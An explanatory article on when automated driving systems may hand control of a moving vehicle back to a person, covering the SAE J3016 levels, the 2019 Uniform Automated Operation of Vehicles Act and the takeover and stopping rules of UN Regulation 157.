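# When an automated driving system may give up control of a vehicle

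## What driving systems do, and how automated driving ends

An automated driving system is hardware and software that can do all the driving of a vehicle for a sustained period, at least under some conditions. A few carmakers sell such systems for motorway traffic jams, and several companies run taxis with nobody at the wheel. Every system has limits. Fog, a broken sensor or the edge of the mapped area can force it to stop driving while the vehicle is still moving at speed among other traffic. Lawmakers, engineers and carmakers disagree about what should happen then. Some would let the system give up control of the vehicle when it reaches its limits. Others hold that it must keep driving until a person deliberately takes over or the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe.

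Most of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. It first issued J3016 in 2014 and wrote the 2021 edition with ISO, the international standards body. A newer edition followed in September 2026.

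J3016 defines the driving task as everything a driver does from moment to moment to move a vehicle through traffic: steering, braking and accelerating, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and using the lights and horn. It excludes deciding whether to travel, where to go and which route to take. A person can therefore hand over the entire driving task and still choose the destination, as a taxi passenger does.

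A system's operating conditions are the circumstances its maker designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. One system may work only on motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, and another only on one military base, in daylight, below 25 miles per hour. The limits of these conditions can be unclear. In an example from J3016, a system that needs visible lane lines meets a short stretch where they have faded. It steers by its map and the vehicle ahead until the lines reappear. When the lines later fade for a longer stretch, the system asks the person in the driver's seat to take over.

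### Who must act when the system cannot go on

J3016 sorts automated features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving anywhere a typical person could drive). The levels describe features, not whole cars, so one car may offer a Level 2 feature for open motorways and a Level 4 feature that parks it. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for how automated driving ends, and they are easiest to tell apart by who must act when the system cannot go on.

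Level 2 systems are driver assistance. The system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when the system misses something, without waiting for a signal. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) lists Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise among the examples. Some of these systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still watch the road. Level 2 is now common in some markets. China's industry ministry put its penetration rate in passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent in July 2026, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

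At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task within its operating conditions, and the person may look away from the road. The person must still act, but mostly when prompted. When the system nears its limits or detects a fault in itself, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the person should promptly resume driving. Under J3016, this person, called the fallback user, should be qualified, able to drive and "receptive". Being receptive takes less attention than being watchful, just as a person can hear a fire alarm without watching it. After the request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. UN rules for one class of Level 3 system require at least ten seconds.

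The fallback user must also respond to some vehicle failures without being asked. A burst tyre or a broken suspension part may not trigger a takeover request, and J3016 relies on the person to feel that something is wrong and take over. The safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises this arrangement in Safe Autonomy's *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021). He argues that a fault evident to an automotive engineer may mean nothing to somebody absorbed in a film, and that a person who does feel a wheel come off in fast rush-hour traffic will probably not react before the car hits another.

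Few Level 3 systems have reached the market. Hua and colleagues counted three makers in 2025. Honda launched its system in Japan in 2021, Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022, and BMW entered the German market in 2024. At the time of the count, only Mercedes-Benz sold its system in the United States, in California and Nevada, for heavy motorway traffic at up to 40 miles per hour.

When a trip cannot continue, a Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which J3016 calls a "minimal risk condition". The people aboard are passengers and may sleep. Waymo's driverless taxis in the United States and Baidu's in China are Level 4. A Level 4 system in a private car may still prompt the person in the driver's seat, for instance where the motorway ends, but J3016 does not count that prompt as a takeover request, because safety does not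 depend on the person responding. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online commentary on the standard, explains that a person prompted to drive must do so at Level 3 to stay safe, but at Level 4 only to reach the destination. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the person's role as "you drive, you monitor" at Level 2, being available to drive at Level 3, and "you ride" at Level 4.

The levels also differ in when the system lets go, and in how fast it must yield to a person who wants to drive. In the 2021 edition SAE International describes the roles this way:

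| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who must act at the system's limits | The driver, unprompted | The fallback user, on request or after an evident vehicle failure | The system |
| When the system lets go at its limits | No notice period | An appropriate time after a takeover request | After a safe stop, or once a person is driving |
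| When a person wants to take over | It lets go at once | It lets go at once | It may delay |

The line between Levels 3 and 4 depends on what counts as a safe stop, and J3016 is loose on this point, allowing a Level 4 system to sometimes simply halt in its lane. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), pointed out that if a safe stop is whatever stop a given system can manage, then a system that can only brake to a halt in its own lane qualifies as Level 4. The typical Level 3 system does exactly that when the person fails to respond, so it would count as Level 4 too, and Level 3 would no longer be a separate level. Smith instead proposes holding every system to the same expectation, that the vehicle should stop outside the lanes of moving traffic unless something other than the driving system, such as a snapped driveshaft or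 a blocked road, prevents it. The maker of a Level 4 system promises that it will reliably meet this expectation, while the maker of a Level 3 system does not, which is why a person has to be on hand. This seems to be the only reading that keeps the two levels distinct, though stopping well is difficult in practice even for a Level 4 system.

### What a level does not settle

A level expresses what the manufacturer designed a feature to do. The manufacturer assigns it, and according to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish it. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a car in Level 3 operation is therefore still the fallback user, despite failing in that role. A prototype driverless taxi with a test driver supervising the whole trip is still Level 4 if the manufacturer intends the finished product to be Level 4. The level does not grade safety or determine who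 pays after a crash. A higher level does not mean a better system either. A Level 4 shuttle on a fenced track may be much simpler than a Level 3 car on an open motorway in the rain.

The 2021 edition of J3016 imposes no requirements and describes its levels as "technical rather than legal". The new edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), states in its scope note that it is not a safety standard. Koopman concludes that a Level 2 or Level 3 car that did only what J3016 describes would probably be unsafe. For example, J3016 treats monitoring the driver's attention as useful but optional, although people are known to supervise automation badly, and to do it worse as the automation improves.

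China's mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect in July 2027, requires them to perform at least as well as a competent and attentive human driver, Global Times reported. China's regulators use the levels to decide which vehicles the standard covers and set its requirements separately.

*Driving Automation Definitions* treats a system's stated level of automation, together with its operating conditions, as a promise from the developer to the public. Whether a court would hold the developer to that promise depends on the jurisdiction.

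### Four endings on one motorway trip

A commuter's car has a Level 3 feature for motorway jams. She joins a jam, switches the feature on and answers messages. Some miles later she decides to stop for fuel, so she takes the wheel and drives to the exit, although nothing has gone wrong and the system has issued no signal. Under J3016, a Level 3 system should give up control at once in this situation, because the fallback user may have felt a fault that the system cannot detect. A Level 4 system may keep control a little longer, for example until the car has left a tight curve.

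Back on the motorway, she switches the feature on again. The jam clears, the traffic speeds up beyond the system's operating conditions, and a takeover request sounds. She puts the phone down, looks up and takes the wheel while the system is still driving, so this time a person has taken over on request.

Now at full speed, she turns on the Level 2 feature. A camera fails, and the feature shows a warning and stops steering at the same moment. This is a drop-out, in which the system disengages itself with little or no warning. J3016 describes a nearly identical case, in which a steering feature can no longer detect the lane markings and the driver is expected to resume steering immediately. She takes over in time because she was watching the road. Had she been reading, the car would have drifted with nobody driving it. Drop-outs can also happen at Levels 3 and 4 if the power or the computers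 fail completely. For such cases, makers may build a separate function that brakes the vehicle to a stop in its lane.

In another traffic jam, she switches to Level 3 and, against the instructions, falls asleep. When the traffic clears, she doesn't respond to the takeover request, so the car slows, stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights. J3016 classifies this stop as a "failure mitigation strategy", not as the safe stop that a Level 4 system must reach. A Level 4 system on the same road could have let her sleep and, if the shoulder was clear, parked there.

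### Control, legal status and blame

Physical control, legal status as driver and blame for a crash can change hands at different moments in a trip like this one, though ordinary speech runs them together. Physical control belongs to whoever or whatever is steering, braking and accelerating at a given instant. SAE International avoids using the word "control" on its own because lawyers and engineers mean different things by it. The legal driver at that instant may be a person, a company or even the system. Blame belongs to whoever must answer for the crash afterwards, through a prosecution, a civil claim or a traffic fine.

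At Level 2, the system handles most of the physical control of the vehicle, and the person remains responsible for the rest of the driving. In October 2025, a Changan car with driver assistance switched on hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. The system had failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, investigators named the driver's over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes. The same article reports that carmakers will bear some of the legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4 under China's new standards.

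Under California police guidance on Level 3 vehicles, a person who does not count as the driver can still commit a driver's offences. The California Highway Patrol's *Interaction with SAE Level 3 Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a bulletin for officers, treats the engaged system as the driver, not the person in the seat. That person may use a phone or watch a video. But if they are distracted and ignore a takeover request, and the car stops in a traffic lane, officers may cite them for stopping on a freeway or impeding traffic. Normal drink-driving procedures also apply, because the person must be able to take over. The bulletin is guidance to police, and courts may disagree.

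A late takeover makes this harder. Suppose the commuter had looked up during the first jam, seen the car closing on a stationary lorry and seized the wheel half a second before an impact that was by then unavoidable. She would have had physical control, but it is much less obvious that she should be blamed for the crash. Whether she had become the legal driver would depend on which rule the legislature had chosen.

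### The main answers

Most positions on when a system may give up a vehicle fall under one of four views:

- Only a deliberate human act ends automated driving, so a system cannot make somebody the driver by letting go; a 2019 model law for US states takes this line.
- A system may hand back control after fair warning, provided that the person has agreed to be ready and gets enough time.
- The human is the driver throughout, and the system is a tool whose failures the driver must be prepared to catch.
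- The vehicle must always be able to park itself, so that safety never depends on a takeover.

Koopman (2022), in *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, states as a principle that a driver may take control where that is safe, but "can never be forced to assume control involuntarily".

The views are partly compatible. A legislature could require every vehicle to be able to park itself and also hold that only a deliberate act makes a person the driver again. Where the views conflict, the disagreement is usually about whether people can take over in time, who is responsible for danger the system created before it gave up control, or whether the system must always obey a human command immediately.

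## The view that only a deliberate human act ends automated driving

The strictest view is that, legally, an automated driving system can never give up control of a vehicle. It may stop steering, but the company behind it legally remains the driver until a person deliberately takes over. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a model law for US states, sets out this view most fully. The commission's members are practising lawyers, judges, legislators and law professors appointed by state governments. They draft statutes in the hope that every state will pass the same text, but a draft has no force until a state enacts it.

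Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who argued for a single standard of safe stopping at every level, was the act's reporter, the person who drafts the text for a committee. According to a biography from Stanford CIS, Smith also co-wrote the SAE levels. The act borrows several definitions from J3016 but treats takeover requests differently. J3016 lets a Level 3 system stop driving after a takeover request, whereas under the act the request does not change who the driver is. According to a summary from the Uniform Law Commission, the act covers only Levels 3 to 5. It leaves out driver assistance, the testing of unfinished systems and remote driving.

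### How automated operation begins and ends

Section 2(4) of the act defines "automated operation", the period during which the company counts as the driver. The period begins when the system starts performing the entire driving task and continues until a human driver or operator, other than the company, terminates it. The definition therefore requires a human act to end the period but not to start it.

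The drafters describe the kind of act that counts in the official comment printed beneath the definition, not in the definition itself. The comment can guide a court but is not part of the statute. The person must use "a command or other deliberate act" that is inconsistent with the system's continuing to do all the driving. Pressing the off button would qualify, and presumably so would taking the wheel and steering. The drafters add that a vehicle whose system has stopped functioning, "whether by or despite its design", can still legally be under automated operation, even if technically it is not. The quoted phrase covers both planned handbacks and unintended drop-outs.

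In *Uniform Automated Vehicle Act*, the Alabama Transportation Policy Research Center (2021) read the rule even more firmly. It concluded that a vehicle that stops operating for any reason other than a human decision, including hardware or software failure, *is* still under automated operation, whereas the comment says only that it "can still be". The definition itself also leaves some room. An earlier draft, by Smith (2017), in *Model State Automated Driving Law*, included the word "intentionally" in the statute. The 2019 definition uses only "terminates", so a court that gave the comment little weight could accept a less deliberate act as ending automated operation.

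Suppose the commuter's car has the Level 3 feature for motorway jams, and its manufacturer has accepted the role of driver under the act. When she takes the wheel to go for fuel, she ends automated operation and becomes the driver. When a takeover request sounds, the manufacturer remains the driver until she actually takes over. If she sleeps through the request and the car stops in its lane with its hazard lights on, the manufacturer is still the driver. The same would be true if the computer failed at 40 miles per hour. Only the camera failure falls outside the act, because she was using driver assistance at the time and had been driving all along.

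A company also stops being the driver when the car arrives. The drafters note that after a successful trip a vehicle may have no operator, because nobody is operating it. The act does not define a trip, but the comment on driver licensing gives examples of where one may end, including a driveway, the kerb outside an office and a space in a parking garage. A freeway shoulder is generally not a destination, so it seems that a company cannot stop being the driver by having the car pull onto the shoulder when the car reaches the limits of its operating conditions.

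The same distinction determines whether a car needs someone with a driving licence aboard. A car that can drive itself only on freeways does, because someone must drive it after the exit. A car that could have made the whole trip doesn't need a licensed person just because it pulled over in an unforeseen blizzard.

### How a company becomes the driver

The act calls the company in this role the "automated-driving provider". The role is voluntary. To qualify, a company must have taken a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, have filed a safety self-assessment with NHTSA, or be on NHTSA's register of manufacturers. It then declares to the state's motor vehicle agency, under penalty of perjury, that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities and that sufficient evidence shows its systems can comply with the state's rules of the road. It also appoints the agency to receive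 legal papers for it, so that anyone who sues over automated operation knows where to serve them. The agency may investigate at any time, at the company's expense, and may withdraw its recognition. The company also designates the vehicles that it will drive.

Companies are under pressure to volunteer because a state may register an automated vehicle only if a provider has designated it, and few people will buy a car that they cannot take on the road. The owner and the provider can be different. In one of the drafters' examples, an automaker sells automated cars to consumers, who register them as usual, but the automaker is the driver whenever the cars drive themselves. In another, a start-up converts ordinary cars into taxis and is both owner and driver.

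The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, objected to this part of the act in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, which appeared a week after the commission published the text. CEI argued that the qualifications would shut out rental firms such as Avis, which buy their cars and do not help develop them. That seems overstated, because a rental firm could own the fleet while the automaker served as provider. The qualifications would matter only if the firm wanted to be the legal driver itself. CEI also objected that the act does not stop cities from imposing their own rules on automated vehicles. It advised states to wait until the commission had fixed both problems, though it called the act "a very positive step" overall. It did not object to the rule that only a human can end automated operation.

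A provider can give up its role by giving notice that it withdraws its designation of a vehicle, and the drafters suggest that a state could require advance notice to the owner as well as the agency. The designation also lapses if the company dissolves. The owner is then left with a car that the state may no longer register for automated use, although the agency can grant a temporary registration for human driving. This weakens the claim that every automated vehicle has an identifiable driver. Smith (2026) told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* that vehicles stay on the road for decades and can outlast their manufacturers. The 2017 draft had a partial remedy for owners, a bond or deposit of at least $10,000 per vehicle to cover the loss in value if the state revoked its registration. The 2019 act has no equivalent.

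### A driver may not let go at speed

The best argument for the rule starts from what the law already expects of human drivers. Someone driving at 70 miles per hour is still the driver after taking both hands off the wheel. If the car then hits another, a court would treat letting go as misconduct, not as proof that the car had no driver. A tired driver may park or give the wheel to someone who takes it, but she cannot make her passenger the driver by announcing that she has stopped driving.

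The act puts the provider in a human driver's position. According to the comment on section 9, every rule of the road that applies to a human driver also applies to the provider during automated operation. If the provider is a driver like any other, it is hard to see why it should be able to give up control in a way that no human driver can.

Smith's wider theory of automated driving also supports this view. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, told three senators that companies drive these vehicles through machine and human agents. On this account, a system that shuts down is rather like an employee who walks off the job, because the employer is still there and must answer for the work. The 2017 draft instead made the driving system itself the legal driver and its provider liable for what it did. Naming the company as the driver suits a rule about failure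 better, since a company normally continues to exist when one of its computers fails.

The comparison with a human driver is strongest where a system gives up control by design. A drop-out seems more like a driver fainting, and US courts commonly excuse a driver disabled by a sudden, unforeseeable illness. The act makes no such allowance for machines. It requires the provider to take reasonable steps to comply with the rules of the road, but also holds the provider responsible for violations that occur anyway. This difference is defensible because a person cannot predict a stroke, whereas a company with 50,000 cars can be fairly sure that some of the cars' computers will fail.

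In the seconds after a total power failure, a company is still the legal driver of a vehicle under the act, but nobody is controlling the vehicle. A defender of the rule would reply that the rule has its effect years earlier, when the company decides whether to pay for a second computer, backup power or a separate function that brakes the car to a stop. The declaration may help too, because a company would struggle to show that a system can obey the rules of the road if it routinely stops controlling a moving car.

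How much the rule affects those decisions depends on penalties, which the act barely addresses. The provider gets the speeding ticket, but the drafters left the level of enforcement open and only suggested that states might track and sanction providers through a system comparable to the one for human drivers. Seven years later, Smith told the Senate committee that local officials still wanted to know how to hold these companies accountable for everyday moving violations.

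Damages could be a stronger incentive than tickets, but the act does not settle who pays them. It leaves existing remedies in place, and those may be weak. According to *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a law review note by Ng (2024), most state product liability laws are far more burdensome for people hurt by automated vehicles than for people hurt by ordinary ones. The rule therefore identifies a driver reliably, but its effect on safety depends largely on law outside the act.

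Requiring a deliberate human act to end automated driving removes one bad incentive. Engineers have to decide what a system should do when it predicts trouble and the person in the seat is distracted. The 2021 engineering paper *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* describes the choice as either handing over and letting the person bear the risk of their own distraction, or continuing in automated mode. Its simulated controller compares two scores, then either begins an emergency stop or issues a takeover request. The paper sets aside whether the driver or the manufacturer would be liable as "likely a philosophical matter", but liability also affects the manufacturer financially. If handing over ended the manufacturer's responsibility, it would gain by handing over early and often, even to somebody who was not looking. If only a deliberate human act can end automated driving,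 the manufacturer gains nothing from an unanswered request.

Under this view, the company stops being the driver once a person deliberately takes the wheel, even in response to the system's request. The company could therefore benefit from a late, alarming request that frightens people into taking control. The drafters saw at least part of this problem, and their comment allows courts to treat automated operation as continuing when a person reasonably takes over to escape imminent harm that the system caused.

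### One driver at a time

Smith also argues for simplicity. The slides for a talk, *Automation*, list "more complex alternatives" to the provider, among them J3016's fallback user and the "user-in-charge", a category of responsible occupant that law reformers in Britain had proposed. The slides argue instead for a simple division between people who mean to be driving and people who are not drivers at all, on the ground that "when everyone is responsible, no one is responsible". Smith (2019) had also presented the provider as the sole legal driver to an audience in Ottawa that June, weeks before the commission approved the act.

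The strict rule's practical benefit is that it makes it easier to establish who was driving after a crash. An investigator only has to find out whether a person deliberately took over. Without the rule, the investigator must also judge how alert the person was and whether the warning was good enough. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), an interview study of people who drive semi-autonomous cars, found accountability "murky" for those reasons when a car "dumps" control on its driver. One participant said that the car hands back control if you are not paying attention, so you could in theory drive off a cliff. The rule would not apply to cars that need constant supervision, but the interviews fairly illustrate the disputes that Level 3 crashes would produce if a person could become the driver without accepting control.

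The drawback of a clean division is that the person in the seat has very few duties. The Law Commission of England and Wales had tentatively proposed that the user-in-charge should keep some of a driver's duties, including those on child restraints, roadworthiness and conduct after a crash. The Uniform Law Commission called this approach thoughtful but rejected it because it would blur the line between human and automated driving. Under the American text, the company would seem to be responsible even for an unbuckled child.

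A drunk fallback user is a harder case, because the act does not require her to stay fit to take over. If the company is the only driver and operator, she may commit no drink-driving offence until she takes the wheel, unless state law also covers people who are neither driving nor operating the vehicle. California's police guidance, however, applies the normal drink-driving procedures to her.

The test of a deliberate act is also harder to apply than it sounds. A participant in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* complained that "just barely tapping" the brake pedal switches the system off, and others had done it by accident. Suppose the occupant of a Level 3 car that behaves this way brushes the pedal while reaching for a bag, and the system disengages at once, in line with J3016. On the drafters' reading, she has not ended automated operation, because she did not mean to. The company is still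 the driver, but nobody is steering the car, and she may not know it. The vehicle's log will record a signal from the brake pedal, but not what she intended.

The drafters concede that a transition can be complex and leave "certain edge cases" to the courts. Other cases might include a passenger who lunges for the wheel, or a driver who nudges the steering to avoid a pothole and expects the system to keep driving. The act could also allow a remote worker, even one acting for the provider, to end automated operation.

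William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, the safety engineer, would rather have legislators write such rules in advance. Their paper *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* proposes a state statute with four operating modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Explicit transition rules would fix when primary responsibility for avoiding harm passes from the computer to the human, and when the human's own negligence counts against them. Widen and Koopman criticize existing law, not the 2019 act. They worry that leaving these questions to judges would delay legal certainty and produce inconsistent results across jurisdictions, and this concern also applies to whatever the act leaves open. The act leaves judges less to decide than existing law does, but they would still have to decide cases about crashes that happen within seconds of a takeover, which are the crashes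 people are most likely to litigate.

A rule with two modes need not depend on intention. In *Submission to NTC*, made to Australia's National Transport Commission in August 2019, Michael Haines, the head of an Australian company called VANZI, similarly argued that road rules should recognise only a person in control or a system in control (Haines 2019). The system would handle any emergency that arose while it was in control. It could hand over only through a managed process that first ensured the person had effective control, and the car would stop safely by itself if there were any doubt about the person's capacity to drive.

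The two tests give different results when a man wakes from a deep sleep and seizes the wheel. Under the deliberate-act test he is the driver, because he acted deliberately. Under Haines's rule the system would remain responsible until he was plainly able to drive. Haines's rule protects him better, but it relies on the system to judge his fitness.

### The effect on part-time automation

Even if these arguments are right, the rule might keep useful products off the market. A company selling a Level 3 feature would have to remain the driver through every ignored request and every failure until someone took over, and it might decide that a traffic-jam feature isn't worth the risk. In a piece on what it called the "hot potato", the Eno Center for Transportation (2017), a transport think tank, doubted that it was fair to expect people to take over safely when a system hands off, but thought that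 the safety benefits of partial automation could be significant.

Nobody can yet measure the act's effect, since it has never been in force. Companies may be more likely to respond by relabelling their systems. The act defines an automated driving system by the capabilities its maker claims, even if the system fails to deliver them, and it does not cover driver assistance. A company can therefore avoid becoming the driver by selling much the same hardware as Level 2 and telling the customer to watch the road. The system may then give up control without notice, and the customer has a legal duty to take over. The 2019 act does not address this gap, which Haines's proposal would narrow by forbidding hands-free driving until a system can take full control.

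### Reception in the states

No state appears to have enacted the act in the seven years since the commission approved it, though legislators have looked at it. The July 2019 text is among the papers of a Montana legislative committee. A November 2021 background paper for the Montana Legislature presented the act as a model, but described it as a framework for testing as well as deployment, although the act excludes testing. The Alabama centre examined the act section by section in 2021, when the state had no provisions on automated vehicles outside commercial use.

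One reason may be that the act came late. According to the Alabama centre, 38 states and the District of Columbia already had legislation or executive orders on autonomous vehicles by May 2021, and these differed widely. Several states define an automated driving system in nearly the same words as the act, but this is weak evidence of its influence because the act took the term from J3016.

States have continued to write their own laws. Five, including Alabama, and the District of Columbia enacted bills on fully automated vehicles in 2024, according to Route Fifty's *Self-driving cars aren't here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* (2024). In 2025, lawmakers in 25 states introduced 67 bills on autonomous vehicles, according to Route Fifty's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025). Utah has its own statute on who is responsible after a takeover request.

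A state also gains less by enacting the act alone, because the act gives out-of-state cars one identifiable driver only if their home states have enacted it or something substantially similar. A car from any other state has no provider in either place. The state it is visiting must then fall back on its older definitions of a driver, under which the occupant, the owner and the manufacturer might all face enforcement.

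Ng finds flaws in the proposal for a uniform law and argues instead for a single federal statute that would override state rules on the design, construction and performance of automated vehicles. Smith opposes federal pre-emption of the states. In February 2026, while the House of Representatives was considering the SELF DRIVE Act, Smith sent the senators a dozen questions about its pre-emption clause. Two of these, on whether a state could still make automated driving companies register with it and whether it could still require them to hold the equivalent of a driving licence, bear directly on the 2019 model.

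## The view that a system may hand back control after fair warning

Under a more permissive view than the model act's, a system may stop driving when it reaches its limits if the person in the seat agreed beforehand to be ready to take over and gets enough notice. Level 3 is based on this arrangement, and in return the person does not have to watch the road.

Supporters of this view argue that Level 3 avoids the problems of the alternatives. Driver assistance requires people to supervise a machine that seldom makes a mistake, which they do badly. A car that can always stop safely without a driver's help is much harder to build. Level 3 automates the dull part of a journey and leaves the rest to a licensed adult who is aboard anyway. A company can sell a system that handles motorway jams before the system can handle slip roads, roadworks and towns.

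The bargain also resembles arrangements that people already accept. A hospital doctor on call may sleep because a nurse stays with the patients until the doctor arrives. The comparison works only if the system keeps driving after it asks the person to take over, so that duty matters as much as the request itself.

Defenders of Level 3 can also appeal to consent. The commuter chose to switch on the traffic-jam feature, and the instructions stated what she would have to do. If she then sleeps through a loud, timely request to take over, she has failed to do what she agreed to do, and it seems harsh to hold the manufacturer responsible. A taxi passenger makes no such agreement. The commuter's consent may be weak in practice, since few buyers are likely to study the handbook's pages on takeover requests, but the driver of an ordinary car consents even less to a sudden fault.

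Whether this arrangement is fair depends on how much warning the person gets and what the car does if the person doesn't respond. UN regulators have set numerical requirements for both.

### Regulation 157, step by step

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation dates from 24 June 2020 and took effect in January 2021, and UN records list 57 parties to it. It belongs to a 1958 agreement under which a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h (37 mph). Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h (81 mph), but above 60 km/h the car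 must be able to change lanes during a stopping manoeuvre.

The system may start only when a person who is in the driver's seat, belted and available to take over deliberately activates it. The data recorder must be working, the system must have passed its own checks, and the road and weather must be suitable. If any of these conditions later lapses, the system must generally issue a takeover request at once.

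The system must check that the person is still available to take over. It must issue a takeover request if the person leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also look for signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movement, or use of the driving controls. Unless at least two separate signs have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds, the system must treat the person as unavailable and give a distinctive warning. If the person does not respond within 15 seconds, the system must issue a takeover request.

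This check applies to the commuter who falls asleep. If her car uses the whole of each interval, 30 seconds pass before the system classes her as unavailable, 15 more before it issues the takeover request, and at least 10 more before the car begins to stop. Her car could therefore travel for nearly a minute with a sleeping fallback user before the stopping manoeuvre started. The system is driving throughout, but for most of that time the person the arrangement relies on to take over cannot do so.

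The rules on timing differ for planned and unplanned events. A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit where its operating conditions end. The system must issue the request to take over early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. For these, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The same applies to any failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation's requirements.

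The system is therefore guaranteed enough road to give full notice only when the event is planned. If a load falls 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h, the car will reach it in less than five seconds, whatever notice the rules require. The system itself must deal with the load. The regulation requires it to be able to stop behind a blocked lane at any speed it operates at, and to keep driving while it asks the driver to take over.

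To ask the driver to take over, the system must show a visual signal and add a sound, a vibration or another physical cue. It must also shut off films, games and other distractions on the car's own screens, though it cannot do this on the driver's phone. Within four seconds the warning must intensify and include a physical cue, such as a tug of the seat belt or a jolt of the brakes. The system may slow the car during this period but normally may not stop it.

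If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins the stopping manoeuvre. It continues to steer the car throughout. The regulation does not provide for the car to drive on with nobody in control after the ten seconds, though people often assume it does.

The table gives the distances for a car that holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal upper limit for a stopping manoeuvre.

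| Time after the request | What the system does | Distance covered from 60 km/h | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Issues the request and shuts off the screens | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 seconds | Has intensified the warning by now | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds | May begin to stop, with hazard lights on | 167 m | 361 m |
| About 14 seconds (60 km/h) or 19 seconds (130 km/h) | Has stopped | 201 m | 524 m |

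At the higher speed, the system must therefore ask the driver to take over for a planned event more than half a kilometre before the limit, in case the driver doesn't respond. Moving to the hard shoulder would take longer, because the car normally has to wait three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before it begins to change lanes. In experiments, people usually take the wheel in much less than ten seconds, but they often drive poorly at first.

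The person can take over from the system by using a dedicated switch, by steering with enough force, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The switch must guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must ensure that the person has control of the steering when the switch turns the system off. During a takeover request, the person can also take over by grasping the wheel if the system confirms that they are attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors.

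These rules mostly solve the problem of an occupant who brushes the brake pedal while reaching for a bag. A light touch should have no effect. A firmer press triggers a takeover request, and it slows the car if it calls for more braking than the system is applying, but the system keeps control unless the occupant is also holding the wheel. When the system gives up control, the car must not switch automatically to a driver-assistance feature that keeps steering or controlling speed, presumably so that nobody believes the car is still driving itself.

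**The stopping manoeuvre.** The system turns on the hazard lights and heads for the least risky stopping place it can reach. A car that can change lanes may stop on the hard shoulder. Other cars stop in their own lane, which is risky where the traffic behind is fast. The person may still take over at any point. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and stays unavailable until the next engine start. The hazard lights stay on, and the car may not move again without human input.

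These steps make Regulation 157 stricter than the fair-warning view or J3016. Under the regulation, a working system gives up control of a moving car only once a person has taken over. The regulation doesn't specify who the legal driver is in the meantime, because it leaves it to the countries that apply it to set drivers' duties.

The ten-second warning does not delay emergency action when a collision is imminent. If only braking harder than 5 metres per second squared could prevent a crash, the system must brake, as hard as the car can if necessary, and it may swerve. It can also delay handing over control until the danger has passed. The regulation does not require the system to avoid every crash, but it forbids the system to switch itself off when a crash is unavoidable, for example by handing control to the driver one second before impact.

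### When the system itself fails

The other exception is a severe failure, which matters most for Koopman's objection to Level 3. Koopman argues that a system can meet the bare definition of Level 3 without being able to keep control through every failure. A takeover request gives the person time to respond only if the system keeps driving for the next few seconds. If the computer or power supply fails, the system may lose control immediately, yet it still counts as Level 3. The person, who was allowed to look away, is then the only safeguard against a failure that came without warning.

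The regulators reply in Regulation 157, which requires an active system to "manage all situations including failures" and not to create unreasonable risk. The regulation distinguishes severe failures from ordinary ones, such as the loss of a single sensor when nothing else threatens safe operation. After an ordinary failure, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over and keep driving for at least ten seconds, so in practice the maker has to fit enough backup sensors to make this possible. A camera fault like the one that ended the commuter's Level 2 steering would not excuse giving up control without notice.

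A severe system failure is a very unlikely one that affects safe operation, such as the loss of an essential control unit. A severe vehicle failure is one that would also hamper a human driver, such as a loss of power, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. In either case, the system may start the stopping manoeuvre at once. Including tyres improves on J3016, which leaves the person to handle a burst tyre.

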